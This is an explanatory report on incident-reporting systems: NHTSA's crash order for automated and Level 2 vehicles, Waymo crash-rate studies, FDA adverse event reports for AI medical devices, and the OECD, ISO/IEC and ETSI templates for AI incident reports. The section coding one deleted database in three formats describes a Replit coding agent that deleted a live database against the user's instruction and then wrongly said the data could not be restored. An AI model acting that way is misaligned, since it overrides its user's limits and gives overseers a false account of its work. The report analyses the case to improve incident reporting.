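These figures are forecasts. In May 2026, NHTSA said that the Level 2 figure was consistent with the reports it had received under the revised rules. At the time, the public files covered crashes reported from 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026. The agency updates the files every month.

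Different reporting rules make it hard to compare the safety of automated driving systems (ADS), with 5,425 initial reports, and Level 2 driver assistance, with 3,704. The ADS total includes 2,615 monthly reports of minor crashes that makers of Level 2 systems do not have to report. The five-day totals are not quite comparable either, because companies have to report tow-aways only for ADS vehicles.

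Level 2 systems are on millions of vehicles, according to NHTSA, whereas robotaxis operate in a limited number of cities. Companies do not have to report to the agency how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the order's data contain no measure of exposure.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that most Level 2 reports concerned Tesla and attributed this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. That is plausible, but the order provides no mileage to check it against. Fleet size may also be only part of the explanation, since companies differ in how many of their crashes they discover.

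NHTSA says that companies sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order, and that it is working with them on corrections. Early entries may also be incomplete because companies must report before they have verified the facts. Companies must add any relevant information they later receive, but they don't have to look for more.

### Unequal detection

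A robotaxi operator runs its own vehicles and records their sensor data and movements, so it can usually learn of a crash quickly and describe it in detail. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some of these cars record little about whether driver assistance was on. Their makers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention the assistance system.

The number of reports a company files therefore depends on four things:

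reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share that meet the threshold × share the company learns of

Suppose two carmakers' fleets each drive 100 million miles with Level 2 assistance on. Maker A's cars have two reportable crashes per million miles, and the company learns of 95% of them through its data links, so it files 190 reports. Maker B's cars have four per million miles, but the company learns of only 40% of them, so it files 160. Maker A looks worse by number of reports, even though Maker B's cars crash twice as often.

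Adjusting for mileage would not correct this error, since both makers' cars drove the same distance. An analyst would need to estimate the share of crashes each company misses, perhaps by comparing its reports with police records or insurance claims. Companies also have less incentive to install better crash sensors, because they can expect better detection to raise their public crash counts.

NHTSA compares filings with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to look for missing crashes. It declined proposals to verify each report independently, saying this would delay important information. That choice is reasonable for spotting defects early, because a few detailed reports of the same fault may justify an investigation even if the agency does not know what fraction of cases they represent.

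### Crashes per million miles

Waymo voluntarily publishes the distance its vehicles drive without a human driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites totals from those disclosures of 170.7 million miles through December 2025 and more than 200 million as of February 2026.

An IIHS study from 2026 combined Waymo's mileage with crash reports filed under the NHTSA order. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles. That implies about 64 crashes:

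64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

The study's rate for human drivers was 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, the same mileage would have produced about 203 crashes. Waymo had 64, so its rate was 68% lower. Because 64 is a small count, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles for Waymo, or a reduction of about 60% to 76%. This range does not account for errors in the mileage or in which crashes were counted.

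Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers depend heavily on which crashes are counted. Human drivers often don't call the police after a minor bump, but a robotaxi operator may have to report one to NHTSA. The IIHS researchers therefore read the federal reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22% of 736 reported crashes on public roads met that standard.

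The 736 crashes involved automated vehicles in general, not just Waymo's. If the same 22% applied to Waymo, its 64 police-reportable crashes would correspond to about 290 federal reports, or 5.8 per million miles. A like-for-like comparison shows that Waymo was safer than human drivers, but comparing 5.8 with the human rate of 4.06 would suggest the opposite.

Human crash rates used as benchmarks also differ. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, roughly half the human rate in the IIHS study. National mileage includes much rural and motorway driving, while Waymo has operated mainly in cities. One figure may also count crashes while the other counts the vehicles involved, so a collision between two cars would add one to the first and two to the second.

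### Waymo compared with human drivers

The best-known peer-reviewed comparison is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and compares Waymo's crash rate with a human benchmark for each of eleven crash types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury also fell significantly.

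An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles and used the same federal crash reports. Per mile, it found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The researchers corrected for vehicle type, road type and crashes that human drivers never report.

Waymo's own researchers wrote both studies. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the crash reports are public, but the researchers chose the benchmarks and corrections, and the mileage data also come from Waymo. The company's simpler public claims call for more caution. In September 2026, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported Waymo's 95% figure, which applies only to serious crashes. These are far rarer than police-reportable ones.

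The IIHS study, conducted outside Waymo, found a broadly similar result. It compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas and years, over about 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, and its single-vehicle crash rate was 85% lower.

The overall result hides large differences between cities:

| City | Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
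| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

IIHS cautioned that the Austin sample was relatively small. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is harder to dismiss, and it means a combined figure depends partly on where the fleet drives. If Waymo moved more of its mileage to San Francisco, its overall advantage could shrink even if the cars stayed the same. Even within a city, human drivers may use different roads and drive at different hours than Waymo's cars do.

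Independent critics have focused on the data. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for automated vehicles. The IIHS researchers had to judge from written reports whether a hypothetical driver would have called the police, and another team might judge differently. They also relied on mileage data that Waymo chose to provide. IIHS concluded that the current system offers no practical way to keep making such comparisons as fleets grow.

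Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they arise when someone seeks payment, regardless of NHTSA's reporting threshold. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for the general driving population, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims also exclude many crashes that other drivers caused, whereas the IIHS figures count every crash involving a Waymo. However, Tilia Gode and Trent Victor co-wrote both the 56.7-million-mile study and the first of these insurance comparisons, so the evidence is less independent than the different data sources suggest.

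Researchers can learn something about other companies even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types between driverless vehicles and human drivers. For example, if human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them at intersections, and an automated fleet has 50 over the same distance, six of them at intersections, then the intersection share is 30% for the human drivers and 12% for the fleet. This comparison can show where a system is relatively strong or weak, but not whether it crashes less often overall, because doubling every type of crash would leave the shares unchanged.

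The evidence so far supports a fairly strong conclusion about Waymo in the places where it has operated, but hardly any conclusions about its competitors. Companies with poor safety records also have less reason to disclose their mileage voluntarily, so the published crash rates may come from unusually safe companies.

NHTSA has so far declined to require companies to report mileage. In its May 2026 notice, the agency said that the order was an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden. The agency can ask for mileage during an investigation, which is enough to examine one suspected defect, but the public still cannot tell which systems are becoming safer. A monthly mileage total for each city would add little work for a robotaxi operator that already logs every trip. Level 2 makers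 would find it harder because they would need to know how far private owners drive with assistance switched on.

### How a new threshold breaks a trend

Suppose that makers of Level 2 systems filed 1,000 reports in the year before June 2025, and that 250 of them were for crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. If exactly the same crashes happened the next year, the makers would file 750 reports, and the 25% drop could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

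The 2025 amendment altered the series in several other ways:

- The damage threshold removed some minor ADS crashes.
- The end of most duplicate filings reduced the number of reports per crash.
- NHTSA's charts began to sort crashes by the system in use, where they had previously used the system fitted to the vehicle.
- A crash that merely involved a vulnerable road user had been enough for an urgent report, whereas the current rule requires that a vehicle struck one.

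Changes to reporting deadlines disrupt the series less, since they mostly affect when a report arrives. Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that the 2023 amendment introduced a five-day track for less serious crashes, but also changed the definition of when a system is "engaged". The new definition can change which crashes count, so the series may have a second break at May 2023.

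When commenters questioned the 30-second window, NHTSA replied that a significant change might make it difficult to compare trends with those under earlier versions of the order.

Analysts can make the two periods more comparable by applying the narrower rule to both. For Level 2, they would remove the older crashes that qualified only because of a tow-away and match the remaining duplicates. Deaths, hospital transports and air bag deployments are reportable under both the 2023 and 2025 versions, so they are the safest basis for a long series. Minor ADS crashes are harder to align because an analyst would have to estimate whether the damage in each older case exceeded $1,000. Rising repair costs will also push more small crashes above that limit. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the 2025 break by using only crashes from 2021 to 2024.

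Even with a perfectly consistent reporting threshold, the monthly crash count would rise steeply as the fleet grew, without the cars becoming any less safe. Waymo's published totals imply that it drove about 29 million miles between the end of December 2025 and its 200-million-mile milestone in February. At the IIHS rate of 1.28 per million miles, there would be about 38 police-reportable crashes in less than two months, compared with 64 in the whole study.

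## Adverse event reports for AI medical devices

For decades, makers of medical devices have reported harm to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises devices for sale. The FDA published its main reporting rule in 1995, and the system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. It now also covers software that reads scans, flags abnormal heartbeats or guides surgical instruments. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counts at least 1,357 authorised devices that use AI, double the number through 2022. Adverse event reports go into a publicly searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

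### Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions

The rule sorts events into deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Deaths and serious injuries are reportable if the device may have caused or contributed to them. A malfunction is reportable even when nobody is hurt, provided that a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The OECD's term for such a harmless malfunction is a hazard, so MAUDE includes many near misses of the kind that the federal crash-reporting order leaves out.

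The table combines FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* with the section of the rule headed *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me*.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days, or in a quarterly summary if eligible |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer only |
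| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days | To the manufacturer within 10 work days | No duty to report |

A manufacturer must file a faster, 5-day report when an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A malfunction that hurt nobody can therefore have a shorter reporting deadline than an isolated death.

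Many adverse event reports for medical devices arrive late. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time and almost 14% late, and the rest had missing or invalid data. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk (class III) devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk (class I) devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

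Each report has a written narrative and coded fields, with one set of codes for the problem with the device and another for the effect on the patient. An international list groups device problems under 27 headings, including output, computer software and usage. In FDA data on all devices for May to September 2026, the most common problem code was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", with 161,618 uses. Reporters chose "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" (14,605 uses) more often than "Computer Software Problem" (9,388).

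### What MAUDE contains on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked the FDA's list of AI devices to adverse event reports filed from 2010 to 2023. The dataset has 823 devices and 943 reports, of which 857 (91%) describe malfunctions, 84 describe injuries and two describe deaths. Malfunctions made up 77% of reports for devices without AI.

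Basic facts were missing more often from reports on AI devices than from MAUDE reports in general:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the blank and "no information" entries listed in the paper add up to 610 of 943, or 65%. Either way, these gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a diagnostic model's accuracy can change with the hospital, the patients and the person operating it. Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps later. In one case, a user of a glucose monitor refused to troubleshoot with the company.

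Two products account for 63% of the reports: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275). Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but the four largest product categories in their table contain only 82%. They warn against reading the concentration as a sign of poor quality, because these manufacturers may just report more diligently. Users can also check a glucose reading or a microbe's identity with a second test, so they may notice errors that would go undetected in other products.

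The event type can also mislead. Both reports classed as deaths involved people who had used the glucose monitor, but neither family blamed the device. A third report, which the company filed as an injury, concerned a heart analysis that wrongly came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment, but the company's investigation traced the error to a human analyst. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were for failing to send emergency alerts, which could be fatal if it happened again.

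Other studies confirm that few AI devices have any reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 events for 36 devices (5.2% of its sample). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found MAUDE reports for 52 of 903 devices (5.8%). The event totals differ between studies partly because researchers have to decide which reports concern AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the official device names have no codes for AI, so its researchers had to screen reports by hand.

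A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied. For 22 of those 43, the researchers found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries, though they searched by manufacturer and device name and may have missed some reports or notices.

### Wrong outputs without a visible malfunction

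Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that this case alone cannot show whether the program malfunctioned, because an 80% chance leaves a 20% chance of no disease. If the program gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are clearly wrong. But this error is visible only across the group, and MAUDE collects reports one event at a time.

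The same difficulty affects several well-known types of AI failure. In concept drift, the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome changes, for example when a hospital uses a triage tool in intensive care after testing it on general patients. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example when a model trained on obese younger men is used on older men who are not obese. Both can reduce accuracy even when the software runs as designed. Babic and colleagues write that the FDA's system provides no way to report either, because neither is an adverse event.

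Errors concentrated in a subgroup are just as hard to find. If a tool is wrong for 5% of 900 patients in one group and 20% of 100 patients in another, it makes 65 errors, an overall rate of 6.5%, and each error looks like an ordinary mistake. To discover that the error rate is four times higher in the second group, someone must know every patient's group, including those of patients the tool diagnosed correctly. A reporter can choose the code for incorrect results, but no code describes errors that cluster in one group or began after a change of scanner.

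Clinicians can also accept a wrong output without knowing it. If a radiologist agrees with software that wrongly marks a scan as clear, the patient goes home and nothing appears to have failed. A report will follow only if a doctor later finds the disease, someone connects it to the software's earlier output, and that person decides the output was a malfunction worth reporting. If each step happened half the time, one missed diagnosis in eight would lead to a report.

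When clinicians notice that a tool is poor, they may simply stop using it. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage product that doctors ignore because it does not help them. Poor usefulness is not normally reportable, so neither the hospital nor the manufacturer would have a reason to file a report. Reports can also overstate device faults, since many of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were user errors such as using expired test strips.

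### Reports without a count of uses

Like the federal crash data, MAUDE has no measure of exposure, as Babic and colleagues note. Hospitals do not tell the FDA how many scans their software read correctly, and the rule does not require manufacturers to include the number of uses in a report.

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its manufacturer added machine learning in 2021. According to Reuters, the FDA received eight reports on the device in about three years before the change and at least 100 after it, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In two cases, patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

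Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons also used the system about nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI made surgery more dangerous.

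### Batching malfunctions into summaries

Under the FDA's Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, which began in 2018, eligible manufacturers can group similar malfunctions and report them quarterly. The programme does not cover deaths or serious injuries. FDAnews' *FDA Finalizes Voluntary Program for Reporting Device Malfunctions* (2018) described the eligible products as class I and II devices that are not permanent implants and do not support or sustain life. Ren and colleagues classed 552 of their 903 AI devices (61%) as eligible.

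Summaries are easiest to justify when the same fault recurs. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to MedTech Dive, and most concern malfunctions. One description with a count of 500 may be nearly as useful to a reviewer as 500 almost identical reports, and it takes the manufacturer far less work. A fixed quarterly schedule can also smooth out spikes in reports when a company clears a backlog.

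The totals are steadier only if analysts count events instead of reports. A manufacturer with 300 similar malfunctions a quarter could go from filing 300 reports to filing one when it joins the programme. A chart of reports would then show a fall of over 99%, even if the number of malfunctions stayed the same.

Grouping reports also removes details that could reveal the cause. If 40 wrong readings came from one hospital after a software update, a summary that listed only 40 incorrect results would hide the connection. For AI devices, the date, site, software version and patient group are often the facts that matter most.

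Under an earlier programme, Alternative Summary Reporting, manufacturers sent the FDA quarterly spreadsheets that the public could not see. KFF Health News found that they had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, writes that the practice concealed severe injuries and kept the public from understanding the risks. The FDA closed the programme in 2019. It released millions of records going back to 1999, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. Much of the damage came from secrecy, which batched reporting does not require. The current malfunction programme makes its summaries public, and the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* names transparency as a key principle.

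Kenner reports that the FDA also continued to allow other summary reports through exemptions it never made public. The reports that are published still have quality problems. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a BMJ study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of 6,308 summary reports, covering 159,503 events from July 2019 to June 2025. In 57% of the reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event without an identified device or use problem, and 55% missed the 30-day deadline. Manufacturers wrongly entered "1" as the number of events in 423 reports, which hid 11,902 events.

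These error rates may not apply to AI devices. High-risk class III devices accounted for 91% of the events, while nearly all AI devices reached the market through routes for lower-risk products. The study still shows that one careless entry can badly distort a batched count. Summaries suit frequent faults whose cause the manufacturer already understands. For new or unexplained AI errors, individual reports are better, or at least a summary that gives each event its own line with the date, site and software version.

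### Proposals for AI devices

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also report to the FDA every quarter, whether or not an adverse event has occurred. These reports would cover significant changes to training data or to the conditions in which customers use the device, and the manufacturer's checks on whether similar patients get similar results. They also recommend assessing performance across demographic groups and stating on the label which populations the developer used for training and testing. Such reports could reveal drift and subgroup errors, but manufacturers could measure accuracy only if they had outcomes for enough patients.

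The FDA has moved in the same direction, though so far mostly by seeking public comment. In September 2025, it asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper considers matching oversight to a device's clinical significance and autonomy. The paper also raises the possibility of monitoring both the manufacturer's own model and the foundation model (the general-purpose model it is built on). This would help when a supplier's update changes a device's answers, but the paper is not even draft guidance and creates no new reporting duty.

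Deswal (2026), in *ThinkTrends’ Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA, Processing Adverse Event Reports*, reports that the FDA has begun using AI agents to process adverse event reports. Software that reads narratives well could correct some wrong event types and find patterns that the codes miss. But it could not determine where an event happened if the reporter left that out, or how many patients a device diagnosed correctly.

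## International templates for AI incident reports

NHTSA's crash form and the FDA's device report each cover one kind of product. A general template has to work for a hiring tool, a chatbot and a driverless car, so it cannot rely on fields such as air bag deployment. Several organisations have published general templates since early 2025, and two of the main ones build directly on a list from the OECD.

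### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's news monitor, its portal of product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources, then added 19 to cover important information that the first ten missed.

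| Group of criteria | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |

The largest cuts were to technical criteria. Of the 30 candidates in the groups on data, model and task, 6 remained (20%), compared with 23 of 58 (40%) in the other five groups. One of the three remaining criteria on the model concerns usage rights, such as whether the licence is open source.

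Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the developer and the system's name and version are all optional. If a reporter leaves out the system's name, anyone looking for duplicates, or for all incidents with one product, would have to search the narratives. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory part short to make reporting easier. They allow other reporting systems to require more, so two countries could use the same framework and collect different facts.

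Some answer formats also make counting difficult. Reporters can select more than one grade of severity, so the grade totals may exceed the number of incidents. The "quantification of harm" criterion lists options such as death, injury and economic losses, with no separate box for the amount.

### The standards that grew out of the list

In spring 2025, the OECD presented its framework to the AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and asked the committee to turn it into a standard. The project, ISO/IEC 25870, had 36 data elements by May 2026. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the project's editor, Michael Garris, describes five categories of elements: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, incident analysis and other matters. The incident category, which describes the harm, is the largest.

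The standard is still at an early stage. In June 2026, ISO listed it as an approved work item with a draft from a working group. Garris gives a target date of 19 October 2027. His slides call the text a "Draft International Standard", but that is also the formal name of a stage the project has not yet reached. The number of elements may still change.

The scope has changed since the original proposal, *ISO/IEC NP 25870*, which the British standards body BSI published. The proposal covered incidents "that have occurred". The working draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", and a note includes near misses. The San Francisco robotaxi that narrowly missed a toddler would therefore be an incident under the draft but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Software could convert one record into the other, because the OECD's severity field includes "hazard" as an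 option, but the total number of "incidents" would still differ between the two systems.

Garris also lists what the standard leaves out, including which events people must report, who must report them and to whom. Even if countries agreed on the fields, their national totals would not be comparable if one required reports of near misses and another did not.

In March 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation for information technology, published the first two parts of a three-part format called AI Common Incident Expression. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory of resources on AI incidents. Each record has seven fields, five of which are required: the format's version and the resource's type, name, address and contact. The resource can be a database, a technical specification, another directory or background information.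 Any server can host and copy the directory, so existing databases could keep their own formats and still be easy to find.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out the incident record itself, which it calls a "common container". The record has 30 fields, one for a version number and one for each of the OECD's 29 criteria. Eight are required: the version number and the OECD's seven mandatory criteria. An annex provides a schema in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data.

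The copying introduced several differences:

- The severity list leaves out "disaster" and includes "incident" twice.
- The list of AI tasks leaves out "content generation".
- The specification's text lets reporters select several answers in many fields or write their own, but the schema allows only one answer from the list.
- The text gives the date as year, month and day, while the schema lists the day first and the year last.
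- The OECD's field for steps to reproduce an incident becomes a field for steps already taken to reproduce it, and the schema describes it as actions taken in response.

The printed schema also has missing commas and other syntax errors, so a program cannot read it until someone repairs it. The errors are easy to fix, but two developers who fix them separately may end up with versions that reject each other's records.

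A more serious omission is that the container has no field for the unique identifier that the first part of the specification defines for each AI incident. If two databases hold reports of the same event, software cannot match them by a shared identifier.

### Linked reports and marked uncertainty

In all of these formats, a report is a single document, although the facts about an incident usually emerge over days or months. Sidhu and colleagues designed their July 2026 template for a series of reports. It works as follows:

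1. The reporter files an initial report with the facts available.
2. The body that receives it assigns an incident ID.
3. The reporter quotes the ID in each follow-up report and in the final one.
4. The system records the time of every submission.

If every report on an incident carries the same ID, an analyst can count the incident once and see which facts changed between reports. Without an ID, 100 incidents with an initial and a final report each could be counted as 200.

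Sidhu and colleagues also propose that reporters mark their entries as known, estimated or unknown, so that readers would not mistake a rough guess at the number of victims for a count. But the template has boxes for these labels in only six fields: the start, detection and end dates, the numbers of affected users and non-users, and the economic damage. It has none for the model's name and version, which a member of the public may not know.

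That gap matters because people often notice failures that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may include engineers with full access to the system, but a customer filling in the template might be unable to give the model version.

The template's last main feature is export in a machine-readable format, so that researchers can add more detailed categories later without asking reporters to start again. However, the template is a printed form with no schema, so two organisations that built software from it would each have to choose field names and date formats.

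The table compares what the formats require. For the July 2026 template, "required" means marked with an asterisk, as 17 of its 30 fields are.

| Information | OECD | ETSI | July 2026 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Required | Required | No field |
| Description | Required | Required | Included, no asterisk |
| Supporting material | Required | Required | No field |
| Severity grade | Required | Required | No field |
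| Type of harm | Required | Required | Required |
| Causal role or factors | Required | Required | Required |
| Date of the event | Optional | Optional | Required, but can be "unknown" |
| System or model name and version | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Affected parties | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Country | Optional | Optional | No field |
| Action taken | Optional | Optional | No field |
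| Link to an earlier report | No field | No field | Incident ID |

A complete July 2026 report would therefore lack three of the OECD's seven mandatory items: the title, the supporting material and the severity grade. A report with only the OECD's mandatory items would lack the date and the model version. The formats cover many of the same subjects but differ in what they require reporters to provide.

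*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists what a mandatory reporting system should collect: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The list draws on reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Sidhu and colleagues note that CSET's harm fields also cover how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. The technical data would include system cards, model cards and datasheets, in which developers describe a system, its model and its data. This makes CSET's list stronger than the OECD's on technical evidence, but a regulator would still have to write the questions and answer options.

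### One deleted database in three formats

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live (production) database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses. Lemkin said publicly that he had told the agent to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to the agent's messages, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin then restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced a separation between development and production databases.

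The table gives one plausible way to code the event.

| Fact | OECD | ETSI | July 2026 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the database | Description | Description | Description |
| When it happened | One date | One date | Start, detection and end dates |
| The AI system's part in it | "Direct cause", perhaps also "human error" | "Direct cause" | "Model issue", "system issue" and "deployment context" |
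| Type of harm | "Economic/property" | "Economic/property" | "Financial harm" or "other" |
| Severity | "Incident" | "Incident" | No field |
| The system's task | "Content generation" | No exact match | "Content generation" |
| Autonomy | Medium or high | Medium or high | Free text |
| Country | United States | United States | No field |
| The instruction to make no changes | Free text | Free text | Free text |
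| The wrong message about recovery | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Recovery of the data | "Remediation" | "Remediation" | Free text in a follow-up report |

All three formats record the basic story, the product's name and, roughly, the type of harm. Other entries conflict. "Direct cause" describes the agent's part in the event, whereas "model issue" refers to a fault in one component, so neither can be converted exactly into the other. "Financial harm" suggests that Lemkin lost money, while "economic/property" also covers the loss of data. The coded fields of the July 2026 template omit the severity grade and the country.

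None of the formats has a specific field for the most instructive fact, that the agent acted against an instruction. The closest OECD criterion covers use of the system in an unintended or wrongful way, but Lemkin was using a coding agent as intended, to write software. An analyst who wanted to count such out-of-scope actions would have to read every narrative, and would miss any case where the reporter hadn't mentioned the instruction.

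Coders can disagree even on the simple fields. One might choose high autonomy because the agent ran the deletion without approval, and another medium because Lemkin was supervising the session. A reporter who believed the agent's message would describe a permanent loss, while one who wrote after the recovery would describe an interruption. The answer to CSET's question about whether anyone could remedy the harm would record this difference directly.

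The July 2026 template handles the changing facts best. Lemkin could have filed an initial report with the end date and the economic damage marked "unknown", then a follow-up with the recovery date. He would still have had to decide which end date to give, because the template defines it as the date when the systems behind the incident returned to normal functioning. That could mean the day the database came back, or the day Replit changed its product so that the agent could not repeat the deletion.

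### Closed categories or free text

Perset and colleagues prefer predefined answers for many of their criteria because these make reports more consistent and easier to compare. A computer can count ticked boxes immediately, and a reporter who sees a list may remember a harm they would have missed when answering an open question.

However, the OECD's categories do not always separate cases that need different responses. One option for the system's role, "overreliance and intentional misuse", covers a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong treatment advice. It also covers a fraud such as the one in the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, in which deepfakes of Brad Pitt helped scammers take €830,000 from a woman. The doctor needs better training or a clearer warning, whereas the fraud requires identity checks and police work. A regulator could learn very little about what to do from a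 total for this category. "Human error" is just as broad, because it includes mistakes by developers, operators and users.

Closed lists also become outdated. The OECD's eight tasks include making forecasts and generating content, but not running commands on someone else's computer, which is how a coding agent deletes a database. Reporters could choose "other", and enough of those answers would show that the list needs a new option. ETSI's schema has no "other" option, so reporters using it can't reveal the gap this way.

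Free text preserves unexpected facts and lets later researchers apply categories that did not exist when the reporter wrote. But it takes extra work, and reporters may leave out what nobody asked about. Sidhu and colleagues try to combine free text with structured fields. For example, their template has an open question about causes, with suggested technical and organisational factors to consider, followed by boxes for data, model, deployment and other issues.

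Combining boxes with a narrative is probably the best option for now. The boxes should cover stable facts such as dates, versions and types of harm, and the narrative should describe how the system failed. A few direct questions would also help, such as "Did the system do something that its operator had prohibited?" A yes-or-no answer to that question would have made the Replit deletion easy to find.

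### Causes now or later

People who report an incident to the OECD must state how the AI system relates to the incident when they submit the report. If a driverless car misreads a sign and crashes, the reporter may be able to identify the AI system as the "direct cause" from the car's logs. But a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis usually can't tell whether the cause was a faulty model, bad training data or a doctor's misreading of the output.

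An early guess about an incident's cause is useful to an authority that has to decide whether to act, but such guesses become a problem if someone later adds them up as findings. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft templates for serious incidents have reporters give only a likely cause at first and the root cause in the final report. Similarly, the July 2026 template has reporters describe what the system visibly did, without explaining it, and then list suspected factors in a separate part of the form, where "unknown" is an option.

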